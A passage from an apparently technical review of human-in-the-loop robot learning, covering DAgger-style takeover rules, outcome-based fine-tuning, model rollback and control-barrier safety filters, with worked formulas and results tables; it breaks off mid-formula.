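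| Task | Frozen policy | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Average success | 33.3% | 30.6% | 75.0% |

The improvement with the marker, from 12 to 27 successes in 36 attempts, is unlikely to be chance. Copying the corrections made tray stacking worse, perhaps because a nudge that suits one slightly crooked tray can spoil the next.

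The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning by outcome, because the copying policy could adjust all seven joints freely, while ARC searched only the directions people had used. Singh and colleagues also trained a copying policy with ARC's directions and limits, but they compared only its adjustments and not its success rate, so we don't know how well copying would have worked within those limits. Its typical adjustment was 0.52 degrees, against 0.14 for ARC. Where the adjustments were more than trivial, the two policies agreed only 38% of the time on which way to move along the main direction. ARC had therefore learned something different from what people did.

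ARC suits tasks that the robot almost completes. Its small, bounded adjustments limit how far a mistake can move the arm. The classifier learns from one operator's habits, so a robot trained by a more patient supervisor would wait longer before adjusting itself.

### Labelling actions by how good they were

Applying reinforcement learning directly to a large vision-language-action policy is harder. Like Diffusion Policy, many of these policies build each action in several steps, and tracing the effect of a value estimate back through all those steps is slow and unstable. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a method that avoids this problem, with its π*0.6 policy.

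RECAP trains a value estimate on recorded attempts and uses it to calculate the advantage of each action chunk:

advantage = rewards during the chunk + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every step, so a situation's value is minus the number of steps still needed. If the value is −200 before a chunk of 16 steps and −170 after it, the advantage is −16 − 170 + 200 = 14, because the chunk made 30 steps' worth of progress in 16 steps. The program labels chunks with a high advantage as good and the rest as bad. As in Gu and colleagues' TIDE, the policy trains on all the chunks with the label as an extra input, but here the label records how well an action worked rather than who produced it. When the robot works alone, the label steers the policy towards good actions.

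RECAP labels every human correction as good. *ROVE* (2026), a paper from XPENG Robotics, disputes this assumption for humanoid robots. Before taking over a humanoid with jointed fingers, an operator wearing a headset has to match the robot's posture with their own body. Even skilled operators then hesitate or pull a hand back before they start to help.

*ROVE* therefore divides each takeover into a period of adaptation and a period of recovery, and applies a large penalty where the adaptation ends. It labels human actions by their advantage, as it does the robot's. It also weights its value estimate towards better outcomes, so an attempt that goes better than predicted shifts the estimate more than twice as much as one that falls equally far short. Without this weighting, a dataset full of clumsy rescues would make a recoverable situation look hopeless. *ROVE* also trains the estimate on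 180 videos per task of people doing the task with their own hands, half of them failures.

Over three rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard, measured over 20 attempts, and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster, measured over 30. The rounds added 232 new episodes for the whiteboard and 270 for the toaster to the more than 200 demonstrations for each task. People controlled the robot for 25.5% of the time in the whiteboard episodes and 4.5% in the toaster episodes. When the researchers used HG-DAgger to copy the takeovers, the robot became hesitant and did worse on both tasks than it had before any corrections.

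### Learning across a fleet

A single robot produces few outcomes in a day, so *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking shop shelves and coolers. The other four, which included brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, took three to five minutes each.

The team first trained the policy and value estimate on 652.5 hours of recordings, about a third of them failures. The robots then practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new experience, while operators took over when necessary. A new policy typically reached the robots 38 seconds after the training program released it. The program shifts the shared policy towards actions with higher values but keeps it close to the original:

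new probability ∝ original probability × exp(Q / λ)

A smaller λ allows a larger shift.

The final policy averaged 95%, compared with 76% before this training and 85% for both HG-DAgger and RECAP. Nearly all of its advantage over HG-DAgger's copying came from the long tasks. HG-DAgger scored 96% on the shelf tasks and the fleet method 99%, while on the long tasks they scored 73% and 91%. Small errors have more time to grow in a long task, and a value estimate can link an early mistake to a failure minutes later.

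The 91% is a score for individual steps, not the share of long tasks completed. Evaluators gave half marks for a step with a minor flaw or one retry. If a task had six independent steps, each with a 91% chance of success, the robot would complete all six in about 57% of attempts. The paper also doesn't report how long people spent controlling the robot, so the gain per hour of human attention is unknown.

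Larger fleets may need people less. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots and no further human actions to learn from.

### What trial and error costs

Learning from outcomes means letting the robot do things that nobody has shown to be safe. In *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), an arm learning to push a plug into a socket triggered 15 emergency stops in an hour of practice without a human supervisor and 2 with one. The method, like ARC, adjusts a frozen policy. With supervision, it raised success on three tasks from 50–80% to over 90% in 40 to 90 minutes. An emergency stop on a factory bench wastes time and may damage a plug, but the same kind of practice with hot water could burn someone.

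The robot also learns only what the reward measures. In Mo and colleagues' bell task, a policy trained without their correction weights often slid in from the side, because the reward counted only whether the bell rang. The operators had guided the arm to press from above, and copying them would have preserved some of that caution without anyone having to specify it.

A wrong reward does more damage than a wrong correction, because it affects every attempt. Liu, Mai and colleagues had people judge success by eye, since the cameras couldn't always show whether the plug was fully in. If a classifier had counted a half-inserted plug as a success, the robot would have learned to stop there.

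These drawbacks are easiest to accept when failures do little harm, success is easy to check and the task needs more precision than people can manage through the controls. Plugging in a memory card meets all three conditions. The pouring robot could practise with cold water, and a scale under the mug could supply the reward, but someone would still have to decide how heavily to penalise a splash relative to the reward for filling the mug.

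## Who decides when control changes hands?

With human gating, as in HG-DAgger, the supervisor takes over at will. Nobody has to program a rule for when to take over, and the supervisor can react to things the robot can't sense. But the supervisor has to watch all the time, and one person can't watch ten robots. The supervisor also has to decide when to return control, which means guessing what the robot will do next.

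With robot gating, the robot works until a signal crosses a threshold and then asks for help, so the supervisor can do other things in the meantime. The signal has to predict mistakes. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers tried several signals that later systems still use or are compared with.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

A robot could hand over control whenever its action differs too much from the expert's, but measuring that difference would mean asking the expert every time. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when the difference would be too large. They tested their method, SafeDAgger, on a car in a racing simulator. A moment counted as unsafe if the policy's steering differed from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The second network predicted these moments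 from the camera image and gave the expert control when it did.

With this network in place, even a policy trained only by copying completed all its test laps. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. This expert was a program that could take over instantly. Because a person who has been doing something else needs time to take over, Zhang and Cho also trained a version to predict disagreement one second ahead, and it showed a similar trend.

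A single limit on disagreement doesn't suit every situation. The pouring robot can stray 5 centimetres from the expert's path without harm while it carries the pitcher across an empty table, but once it is pouring, straying 2 centimetres may be enough to miss the mug.

### Disagreement among several models

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a measure of the policy's uncertainty that doesn't involve the expert. It trains several networks on the same demonstrations and measures the variance of their actions. The networks output nearly the same action in situations that the demonstrations cover well, and their actions vary more in unfamiliar ones. The policy may act only if this variance is below one limit and the difference between its action and the expert's is below another.

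The limit on doubt matters because a policy's action can match the expert's by chance. In a test with a simulated pendulum, the limit on disagreement alone let the policy take control in scattered and often dangerous situations where this happened. The limit on doubt let it take control only in situations close to its training data. All the experiments were simulations in which the expert's action was always available for comparison.

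Doubt measures how unfamiliar a situation is, but familiar situations can also be dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem with bottlenecks, where even an expert has to pass close to danger. Every pouring demonstration includes the moment when the spout crosses the rim of the mug. The networks have been trained on many examples of it and produce similar actions, so the robot doesn't signal for help at the point where a small error spills hot water.

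Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, find bottlenecks by looking at how fast people moved. People slow down when they need to be accurate, so the program learns the demonstrators' usual speed in each situation and calculates

risk = variance of the networks' actions / demonstrators' speed

The same doubt therefore counts ten times as much where people moved at 2 centimetres a second as where they moved at 20.

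Four people used this method to train a real arm to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. Every attempt during training succeeded, compared with about 40% under EnsembleDAgger. Afterwards, the arm working alone succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at the first task and 85% at the second, compared with 42.5% and 55% after training with EnsembleDAgger. The participants had experience with robots and practised beforehand. A novice might slow down because the controls are confusing, and the robot would then ask for help where there is no danger.

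### Separate thresholds for handing over and taking back

SafeDAgger uses one threshold both to request help and to end it. If the prediction hovers around that threshold, control keeps switching back and forth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, calculate what this costs the supervisor:

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of human actions)

L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Suppose L is 5 and the supervisor makes 20 actions in total. If the supervisor spreads those actions over ten takeovers, control switches 20 times and the burden is 20 × 5 + 20 = 120. If the supervisor makes them in two takeovers of ten actions each, control switches four times and the burden is 4 × 5 + 20 = 40.

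LazyDAgger therefore sets a lower threshold for returning control than for requesting help, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at another. During a takeover, it compares the supervisor's actions directly with the policy's proposals instead of predicting the difference.

When a real two-armed robot had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and SafeDAgger in 2. LazyDAgger switched control 21 times, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger, but needed 43 human actions, compared with 34. By the formula, LazyDAgger burdens the human less whenever a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. SafeDAgger often returned control before the robot was past the difficult part. LazyDAgger failed twice, both times because the robot never requested help, and a better rule for ending takeovers can't fix that.

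### Novelty and risk within a budget

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help if either novelty or risk is too high. Novelty is the disagreement among several networks. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the current policy will complete the task, with later success counting for less. Including risk means the robot can ask for help even at a familiar bottleneck if it tends to fail there. Oh and Matsubara object that learning to estimate risk this way takes hundreds of collisions.

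The supervisor sets a budget for requests instead of choosing thresholds. With a budget of 1%, the program sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of the policy's past situations exceeded. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of time steps and risk at 0.79%. The total was nearly twice the budget because each signal has its own 1%. The budget doesn't limit how long each takeover lasts.

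These are the results for the ring task, with the takeovers and human actions counted per training episode:

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Human actions | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Supervisor | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 |

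ThriftyDAgger did better than HG-DAgger, in which a person chooses when to step in, but it also collected more than twice as many human actions per episode. The extra data can't fully explain the improvement, since a version without the novelty signal collected 35.1 actions per episode and scored only 49 out of 100. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger scored 12 out of 15 and HG-DAgger scored 10 out of 15, a difference too small to show which is better.

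Robot gating has a clearer advantage when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger, people only watched and corrected the robots, which completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, people played a card-matching game between requests, and the robots completed 9.2. SafeDAgger interrupted people 22 times on average, and its robots completed only 3.0 tasks, so a poor signal for when to ask for help can be worse than having people watch constantly.

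A robot that asks for help has to be able to wait for it. The pouring robot can wait while it holds the pitcher upright, but not once the water is flowing.

### Using corrections to adjust the robot's uncertainty

Suppose the supervisor used to want the mug filled to the brim but now wants it half full. An ensemble of networks trained on the old demonstrations will agree on the wrong amount. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes ConformalDAgger, which uses corrections during an episode to update the robot's uncertainty.

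The method builds on conformal prediction, which puts a range around a model's prediction and adjusts its width until the range contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Here, the prediction is the robot's next action and the right answer is the supervisor's action. The range widens when the supervisor's action falls outside it and narrows a little when the action falls inside. When the range becomes wider than a fixed limit, the robot asks for help.

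The program can check the range only when the supervisor provides an action, so the update is

q_new = q + (γ / p) × (miss − α) × feedback

Here q is the margin on each side of the robot's action, and α is the share of misses the designer will accept. *Miss* is 1 if the supervisor's action fell outside the range and 0 if inside. *Feedback* is 1 if the supervisor provided an action and 0 otherwise. p is the chance of feedback at that step, and γ sets the size of the adjustment.

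Suppose the margin starts at 1 centimetre, α is 0.1, γ is 0.2 centimetres and p is 0.2, so γ / p is 1 centimetre. Three steps might go like this:

| Step | Supervisor's action | Change in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm from the robot's, a miss | 1 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.9 cm | 1.9 cm |
| 2 | None | 0 | 1.9 cm |
| 3 | 0.5 cm from the robot's, inside the range | 1 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.1 cm | 1.8 cm |

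The range is now 3.6 centimetres wide. If the third step had been another miss, the margin would have grown to 2.8 centimetres and the range to 5.6. With a limit of 5 centimetres, the robot would have asked for help. The method assumes that the supervisor always answers a request, so p would rise to 1 and each later adjustment would be a fifth as large.

One miss adds as much to the margin as nine hits remove, so the margin settles only when about one action in ten is a miss. Dividing by p, the chance that a step gets feedback, makes up for the steps without it. If one step in five gets feedback, each of those steps counts five times.

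### What the coverage result promises

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average share of misses can be from α. When γ and p stay constant, their formula simplifies to

|average share of misses − α| ≤ (B + γ / p) / (γT)

T is the number of steps, and B is the largest possible difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's. The right side shrinks towards zero as T grows, so in the long run the range contains the supervisor's action at the chosen rate. This holds no matter how the supervisor's preferences or the surroundings change.

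The limit is weak for short runs. If B is 20 centimetres in the worked example, the right side is 105 / T. The share of misses is then within about 1 percentage point of the target after 10,000 steps and within 10.5 points after 1,000. After 100 steps the limit is more than 100 points, so any share of misses would satisfy it. ConformalDAgger resets its margin at the start of every episode, and the simulated episodes lasted at most 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and that the limit is loose when runs are short and feedback is rare.

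The proof also assumes that p is known and that, in a given situation, the chance of feedback doesn't depend on whether the robot is wrong. But people usually step in because the robot is wrong. The feedback then includes too large a share of misses, so the margin grows too wide and the robot asks for help too often. If the supervisor tends to look away at difficult moments, the margin will be too narrow, which is more dangerous.

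The proof averages over the random arrival of feedback, so for a finite number of steps the limit applies to the average over many runs. In any one run, the robot might get no feedback, and then the margin would never change, however many mistakes the robot made.

### Testing ConformalDAgger

In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to one place, and the expert later chose another. The expert gave unrequested feedback at 20% of steps. When the goal changed, ConformalDAgger raised the expert's share of steps from about 20% to about 60%, while EnsembleDAgger stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's share of misses peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. ConformalDAgger also learned the new goal faster, with fewer interventions than LazyDAgger.

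ConformalDAgger had an advantage over EnsembleDAgger only when the expert's goal changed. The two performed about equally well when the goal stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed.

The team then taught a seven-jointed arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. The operator gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. To satisfy the assumption about feedback, the interface prompted the operator at random 20% of the time instead of letting them choose when to step in. Each time, the operator steered for 16 steps, and then the robot resumed unless it needed more help.

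ConformalDAgger requested much more help after the switch to a zigzag, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger requested only slightly more. After 25 episodes and retraining, the robot trained with ConformalDAgger made a clearer zigzag, though the researchers judged the strokes only by eye. The test doesn't show how the method would work with people who step in when they see a mistake.

### Why average coverage doesn't protect a single action

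Suppose the pouring robot takes 1,000 actions and the supervisor's preferred action falls outside the robot's range 100 times. That meets a 10% target, even if all 100 misses happen while the spout is next to someone's hand and the other 900 actions are easy steps across an empty table. A useless rule could also meet the target by using an enormous range for nine steps out of ten and no range for the tenth.

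Also, the margin grows only after the supervisor has shown that the robot was wrong, and by then the water may already have spilled. Even if the supervisor's action falls inside the range, the robot's action wasn't necessarily safe. With a margin of 2 centimetres, the two actions can be 2 centimetres apart, which might be the distance between the mug and a hand.

ConformalDAgger is therefore better suited to detecting when the robot needs more teaching than to preventing a particular accident. Preventing one requires checking each action before the robot carries it out.

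### Showing the supervisor what comes next

A person can do some of this checking if they can see the robot's plan. In PHIL, the method in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the supervisor wears a headset that draws the planned path of the gripper's two fingertips in the workspace. The path covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half second. If it leads somewhere bad, the supervisor takes over before the robot gets there. The headset keeps showing new plans during the takeover, so the supervisor can wait for a good one before handing back control.

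This also produces useful training pairs. Each pair consists of a plan that the supervisor rejected and the motion that the robot carried out instead, both from the same starting point. Training then adds the penalty

−ln σ(β × [loss on the rejected plan − loss on the executed motion])

Each loss measures how poorly the policy fits a motion, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty falls as the policy comes to fit the executed motion better than the rejected plan.

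On real tasks such as folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot, PHIL averaged 70.3% success with a diffusion policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a vision-language-action policy, PHIL averaged 76.9%, compared with 57.8% for HG-DAgger. In each condition, each method learned from five episodes with corrections.

PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both the timing of corrections and the training method, so the researchers also tested these separately. These are the average success rates over four tasks with the fewest demonstrations:

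| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preferring corrections to rejected plans (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview helped a great deal when the policy learned from both corrections and rejected plans, but did little when it only copied corrections. However, copying a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well as PHIL, while PHIL's training did very badly when given the same mixture. A team that can't be sure its supervisors will always step in early might be better off copying.

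The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Late corrections, which start after a mistake, include the movements that recover from it, and a policy can learn to make these movements when nothing has gone wrong. Over 120 successful episodes, policies trained by copying late corrections made 214 unnecessary recoveries, compared with 21 for policies trained on early ones.

The researchers didn't measure how many collisions the preview prevented. The preview shows only the gripper's path, so the supervisor can't see where the robot's elbow will go. The preview's 1.5 seconds is also less than the two to four seconds people typically took to step in during Pang and colleagues' experiment.

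### A program that decides when to step in

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, give most of the supervisor's job to a program. The robot learns by trial and error using HIL-SERL, and a second program, the scheduler, learns which of three controllers should run:

- the policy that is being trained
- a controller that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration
- a scripted plan that uses the estimated positions of objects, and can, for example, reopen the gripper and try a failed grasp again

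The scheduler estimates each controller's value from the task reward, minus penalties for using either kind of assistance and for running any controller for a long time. It then picks the available controller with the highest value. If it always picked the most reliable one, improvements in the policy could go undetected, so the system makes the policy work without assistance at regular intervals. These periods become longer if the policy makes good progress and shorter if it strays.

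On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL with a human supervisor. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

Outside the 0.77% of the time when a person was in control, the policy often had automatic help. Assistance of some kind controlled 56% of steps, and nearly all of it was automatic. The team tried removing the scripted plan on two tasks, and success fell to zero on both. When the team chose among the controllers at random with fixed probabilities, success was 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler. Much of the saving in human effort during training therefore depended on someone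 writing a good script beforehand.

The scheduler's reward measures progress on the task and has no term for danger. Lin and colleagues leave safety to a person who can override the system, and who has to keep watching even though they rarely use the controls. Most human takeovers came early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states.

### The handover itself

Even a well-timed takeover can cause an accident if the handover is handled badly. For example, the robot could resume a plan from before the takeover, so TIDE deletes any queued actions. PHIL keeps planning during the takeover, and each new plan replaces the last, so the robot resumes with a plan that is at most half a second old. The arm can still jump, because PHIL's plans consist of absolute positions. If the supervisor has moved the arm 5 centimetres since the latest plan, the next target may be 5 centimetres away.

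The operator's device can cause a larger jump. Imagine that the gripper is 40 centimetres from the edge of the table and the operator's hand is at a point that corresponds to 70. If the robot copies the hand's position, it will lurch 30 centimetres as soon as the operator takes control. PHIL avoids this by using only the hand's movement since the takeover began:

target = gripper's position at takeover + (hand's position now − hand's position at takeover)

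If the hand moves from 70 to 72, the gripper moves from 40 to 42. Ai and colleagues instead used motorised miniature arms that follow the robot, so the operator's device already matches the robot's pose. Singh and colleagues avoided a full handover by using additive nudges.

Compliant control, such as impedance control, reduces the harm from any jump that remains. It pulls the arm towards its target with a simulated spring, so the force is roughly the spring's stiffness multiplied by the distance to the target. A 5-centimetre jump in the target produces a force of 100 newtons at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, but only 10 newtons at a stiffness of 200. A compliant arm still moves towards the wrong target, though, and even a gentle push can tip a pitcher. Limits on speed and acceleration help by spreading the change over time.

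The system also needs a rule for who has control if the connection to the operator fails. In PHIL, the operator holds a trigger to steer, and releasing it returns control to the policy at once. If the software treated a lost signal as a released trigger, it would give control back to the policy whose plan the operator had just rejected. It would be better for a lost signal to stop the robot, as releasing a button does in the interface that Oh and Matsubara used. Their robot follows the operator's hand only while the operator holds the button, and after a release the operator has to align the hand and robot again before continuing.

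A robot can tell a lost connection from a deliberate release if the operator's device sends it messages at regular intervals. When the messages stop, a fallback controller on the robot should take over, since it doesn't need the connection. For most tasks, it can stop the arm. If the robot is pouring water from a pitcher, the water would keep flowing after the arm stopped, so the controller has to tilt the pitcher upright first.

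## What keeps the robot safe while its model is being updated?

Suppose the pouring robot tips the pitcher while a hand is still beside the mug. The supervisor takes over, and the correction goes into the training data. Until a revised model is working reliably, four dangers remain:

- **Repeated mistake.** The old model is still in service, so the robot may tip the pitcher too early on the next pour as well.
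- **Unfinished model.** The robot acts on a network in the middle of training. It may have lost the old timing without having learned the new one.
- **Rough switch.** The new model takes over during a motion. If the old one was carrying the pitcher around the left of a vase and the new one prefers the right, the arm may swing back into the vase.
- **New fault.** The new model waits for the hand to leave but grips the handle badly, because training changed weights that both skills use.

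No single protection removes all four:

| Protection | Repeated mistake | Unfinished model | Rough switch | New fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a copy | No | Partly | No | No |
| Switch between episodes and clear queued actions | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keep the last good checkpoint | No | No | No | Ends it once someone notices |
| Reduce speed and force | Less harm | Less harm | Less harm | Less harm |
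| Stop, or exclude the situation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safety filter, shield or fallback controller | For stated limits | For stated limits | For stated limits | For stated limits |
| Small adjustments to a frozen policy | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Certified region of parameters | No | For listed situations | No | For listed situations |

### Changing models between episodes

A training program can change one copy of the policy while the robot runs another, as in TIDE and the system in *Rollback* (2026). The robot never waits for training, so its policy may be slightly out of date. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system that trains while the operator resets the scene and starts the next episode only after both have finished. The robot therefore never acts on a partly updated policy, but a slow update keeps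 the operator waiting.

Training a copy of the model prevents a mixture of old and new weights, but a complete set of weights can still come from the middle of training. Wang and colleagues' fleet, for instance, ran successive checkpoints while training continued. Only a test can show whether the latest checkpoint is ready.

Switching models between episodes prevents a rough transition, provided that the system also clears any queued actions, as TIDE does. Smoothing the transition between the old and new models' actions is a poor substitute. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that averaging two different plans can produce a motion that belongs to neither, such as a path through a vase when one plan goes left of it and the other goes right.

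A robot that works continuously has no episodes, but it could switch to new weights when its gripper is empty and its arm is at rest. A robot that learns from pushes can't wait even that long, because the new weights are supposed to change the motion already under way. In that case, the arm's compliance, its speed limit and any safety filter have to provide the protection.

The new model also has to work with the rest of the robot. If the old policy output joint positions and the new one outputs changes in position, a controller still set up for positions would respond to a request to turn a joint by 0.02 radians by moving it almost to its zero position. Gao and colleagues recommend checking the sensor inputs, action format, controller settings, monitors and filters before a new policy takes effect. Restoring an earlier policy requires the same checks. If someone has recalibrated the camera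 since the last good checkpoint, restoring only the weights could make the robot reach for the wrong place.

### Keeping the old model ready

In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps the old policy available while it tests a new one. A language model writes short programs that call either a vision-language-action policy or scripted movements. The system trains the policy on successful movements from its own attempts, without human corrections.

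When the robot uses a skill that training was meant to improve, it tries the new policy first. If that fails, it falls back on the old policy or a scripted movement. After a set number of attempts, the system adopts the new policy only if it does better on those skills without doing too much worse on other skills. The system can reject a clearly bad policy sooner.

Across ten simulated tasks, the system rejected 5 of 12 new policies. Its final success rate averaged 73.8%, compared with 64.8% for a version that never updated the policy. A third version, which trained on a fixed schedule and used every new policy unchecked, reached only 65.8%. Rejecting bad policies can't explain the whole difference, since the full system also chose when to train.

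On a real robot, the system's check blocked training for a task that involved putting mustard in a bowl and carrots in a pot. When the researchers skipped the check and updated the model anyway, success fell from 8 of 20 attempts (40%) to 4 of 20 (20%), a difference that could be due to chance.

A rollback can involve more than restoring weights. In this system, the language model keeps notes about which methods have worked, and after a bad candidate, these include warnings against using the policy. After restoring the old policy, the system marks those notes as unverified, because otherwise the robot might avoid skills that the old policy performs well.

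Testing a new policy on real work exposes people and objects to its faults. This may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a dropped carrot. But if the robot is handling hot water, someone could be burned before the fault is noticed, and restoring the old checkpoint only prevents further injuries.

### Limiting harm while the fix is pending

Halving an arm's speed cuts its energy of motion to a quarter and gives people twice as long to react. People in Pang and colleagues' experiment typically took two to four seconds to step in, and an arm slowed to 5 centimetres a second would move only 10 to 20 centimetres in that time. Limiting the arm's force reduces the harm if a collision still happens.

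Slowing the robot down has drawbacks. A policy trained at normal speed may behave differently when the arm lags behind its expected position. Gu and colleagues train on copies of their recordings at different speeds, which should help with moderate changes in speed. Slowing down also does little about spills, because water falls at the same speed however slowly the robot moves the pitcher.

To avoid repeating a mistake, the robot has to stay out of the situation where it happened until a model with the fix has passed its tests. Reducing speed and force isn't enough. If the robot can recognise a hand beside the mug, it can refuse to pour there and carry on with other work. If it can't reliably recognise the situation, the safe choice is to suspend pouring altogether. Either way the robot does less work until the update is finished, so a long update may tempt people to accept a fix before they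 have tested it properly.

### Checking every action against a limit

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. One common kind uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller.

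For a gripper approaching a wall, h can be the distance d to the wall. If v is the approach speed, then dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α at 2 per second, a gripper 0.10 metres from the wall can approach at up to 0.2 metres a second. If the policy outputs 0.5 metres a second, the filter cuts it to 0.2. At 0.05 metres, the limit drops to 0.1 metres a second. A gripper that starts at 0.10 metres and always moves at the limit would be 1.4 centimetres from the wall after one second and 0.2 centimetres after two, but would never touch it.

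A computer checks the condition at intervals, so the proof needs a version that works in steps. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Certificated Actor-Critic*, use

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) × h(now)

with a between 0 and 1. If h is zero or more now, the right side is zero or more, so the next h is too. Repeating the argument covers every later step. In the wall example, a gripper moving at 0.2 metres a second covers 1 centimetre between checks 0.05 seconds apart. That leaves 9 of the 10 centimetres, so a is 0.1. If the checks were 0.6 seconds apart, the gripper would cover 12 centimetres and hit the wall before the next one.

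The filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the policy's output. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this choice that a computer can evaluate quickly. Suppose the policy outputs a gripper speed of 0.5 metres a second towards the wall and 0.3 along it, and the limit towards the wall is 0.2. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 metres a second and leaves the motion along the wall unchanged.

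The condition doesn't depend on how the policy works or whether it has finished training, so a filter can protect against unfinished models and new faults without anyone inspecting the network. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfect filter, a robot that starts safe stays safe whatever sequence of policies a learning algorithm produces.

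### What the guarantee needs

A real filter can offer this guarantee only if three conditions hold:

- **A correct model of how the robot moves.** The wall example assumes that the gripper can change speed instantly. If it can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, stopping from 0.5 metres a second takes 12.5 centimetres, so a gripper already moving that fast 10 centimetres from the wall will hit it. If the filter had been running earlier, it would have begun slowing the gripper at 25 centimetres, which this braking limit allows.
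- **Sound sensing.** Suppose the robot overestimates every distance by 3 centimetres. At the moment of contact, it still measures 3 centimetres of space and permits 6 centimetres a second. Subtracting the largest likely error from each measurement prevents this, at the cost of keeping the robot further from everything.
- **A feasible safe action.** Replace the wall with a hand that is 10 centimetres away and moving towards the gripper at 1 metre a second. To satisfy the condition, the gripper would have to retreat at 0.8 metres a second. If its top speed is 0.5, no permitted action exists.

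Someone also has to choose the right limit, because a filter that measures only the distance to walls would let the robot pour water over a person's hand.

These conditions can fail even in simulation. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several protections on four simulated systems. With a filter based on a control barrier function, a four-legged robot had about 17,500 violations per run, so at least one condition for the filter's guarantee must have failed.

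Even a filter that works can leave the robot stuck. Suppose the mug is directly behind a box. The policy keeps commanding the arm to move forward, and the filter keeps cancelling the motion. Chen and colleagues explain that filtered robots can come to rest in the wrong place, circle or drift away, even if the controller would always reach its goal without the filter. Where the safe space surrounds an obstacle, even the best possible design leaves one unwanted resting point, but it is unstable, so the slightest disturbance will dislodge the robot. Their method tunes the controller and filter together to avoid worse cases. They tested it in simulations of simple linear systems, which are much easier to analyse than an arm with a neural network policy.

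### Shields and fallback controllers

A shield restricts discrete choices much as a barrier condition restricts continuous motion. Engineers first reduce the world to a finite number of situations, using facts such as whether the lid is on, whether the pitcher is over the mug and whether a hand is nearby. A program then marks every choice that could lead to a forbidden situation, and works backwards to mark choices that lead to situations with no safe way out. While the robot runs, the shield blocks the marked choices.

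This suits the pouring robot's graph of steps. A shield could block "tilt" whenever a hand is near the mug, even if a faulty correction had added an edge leading to that step. But the protection depends on the simplification. If "near" means within 10 centimetres, the shield won't block "tilt" when a hand is 11 centimetres away and moving towards the mug.

A fallback controller takes over completely. Simplex, a design that Cao and colleagues use as a starting point, combines a learned policy with a simple controller that engineers have analysed in advance. A monitor calculates the remaining safety margin from the robot's state, and in a simplified version the formula could be

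margin = 1 − (position / position limit)² − (tilt / tilt limit)²

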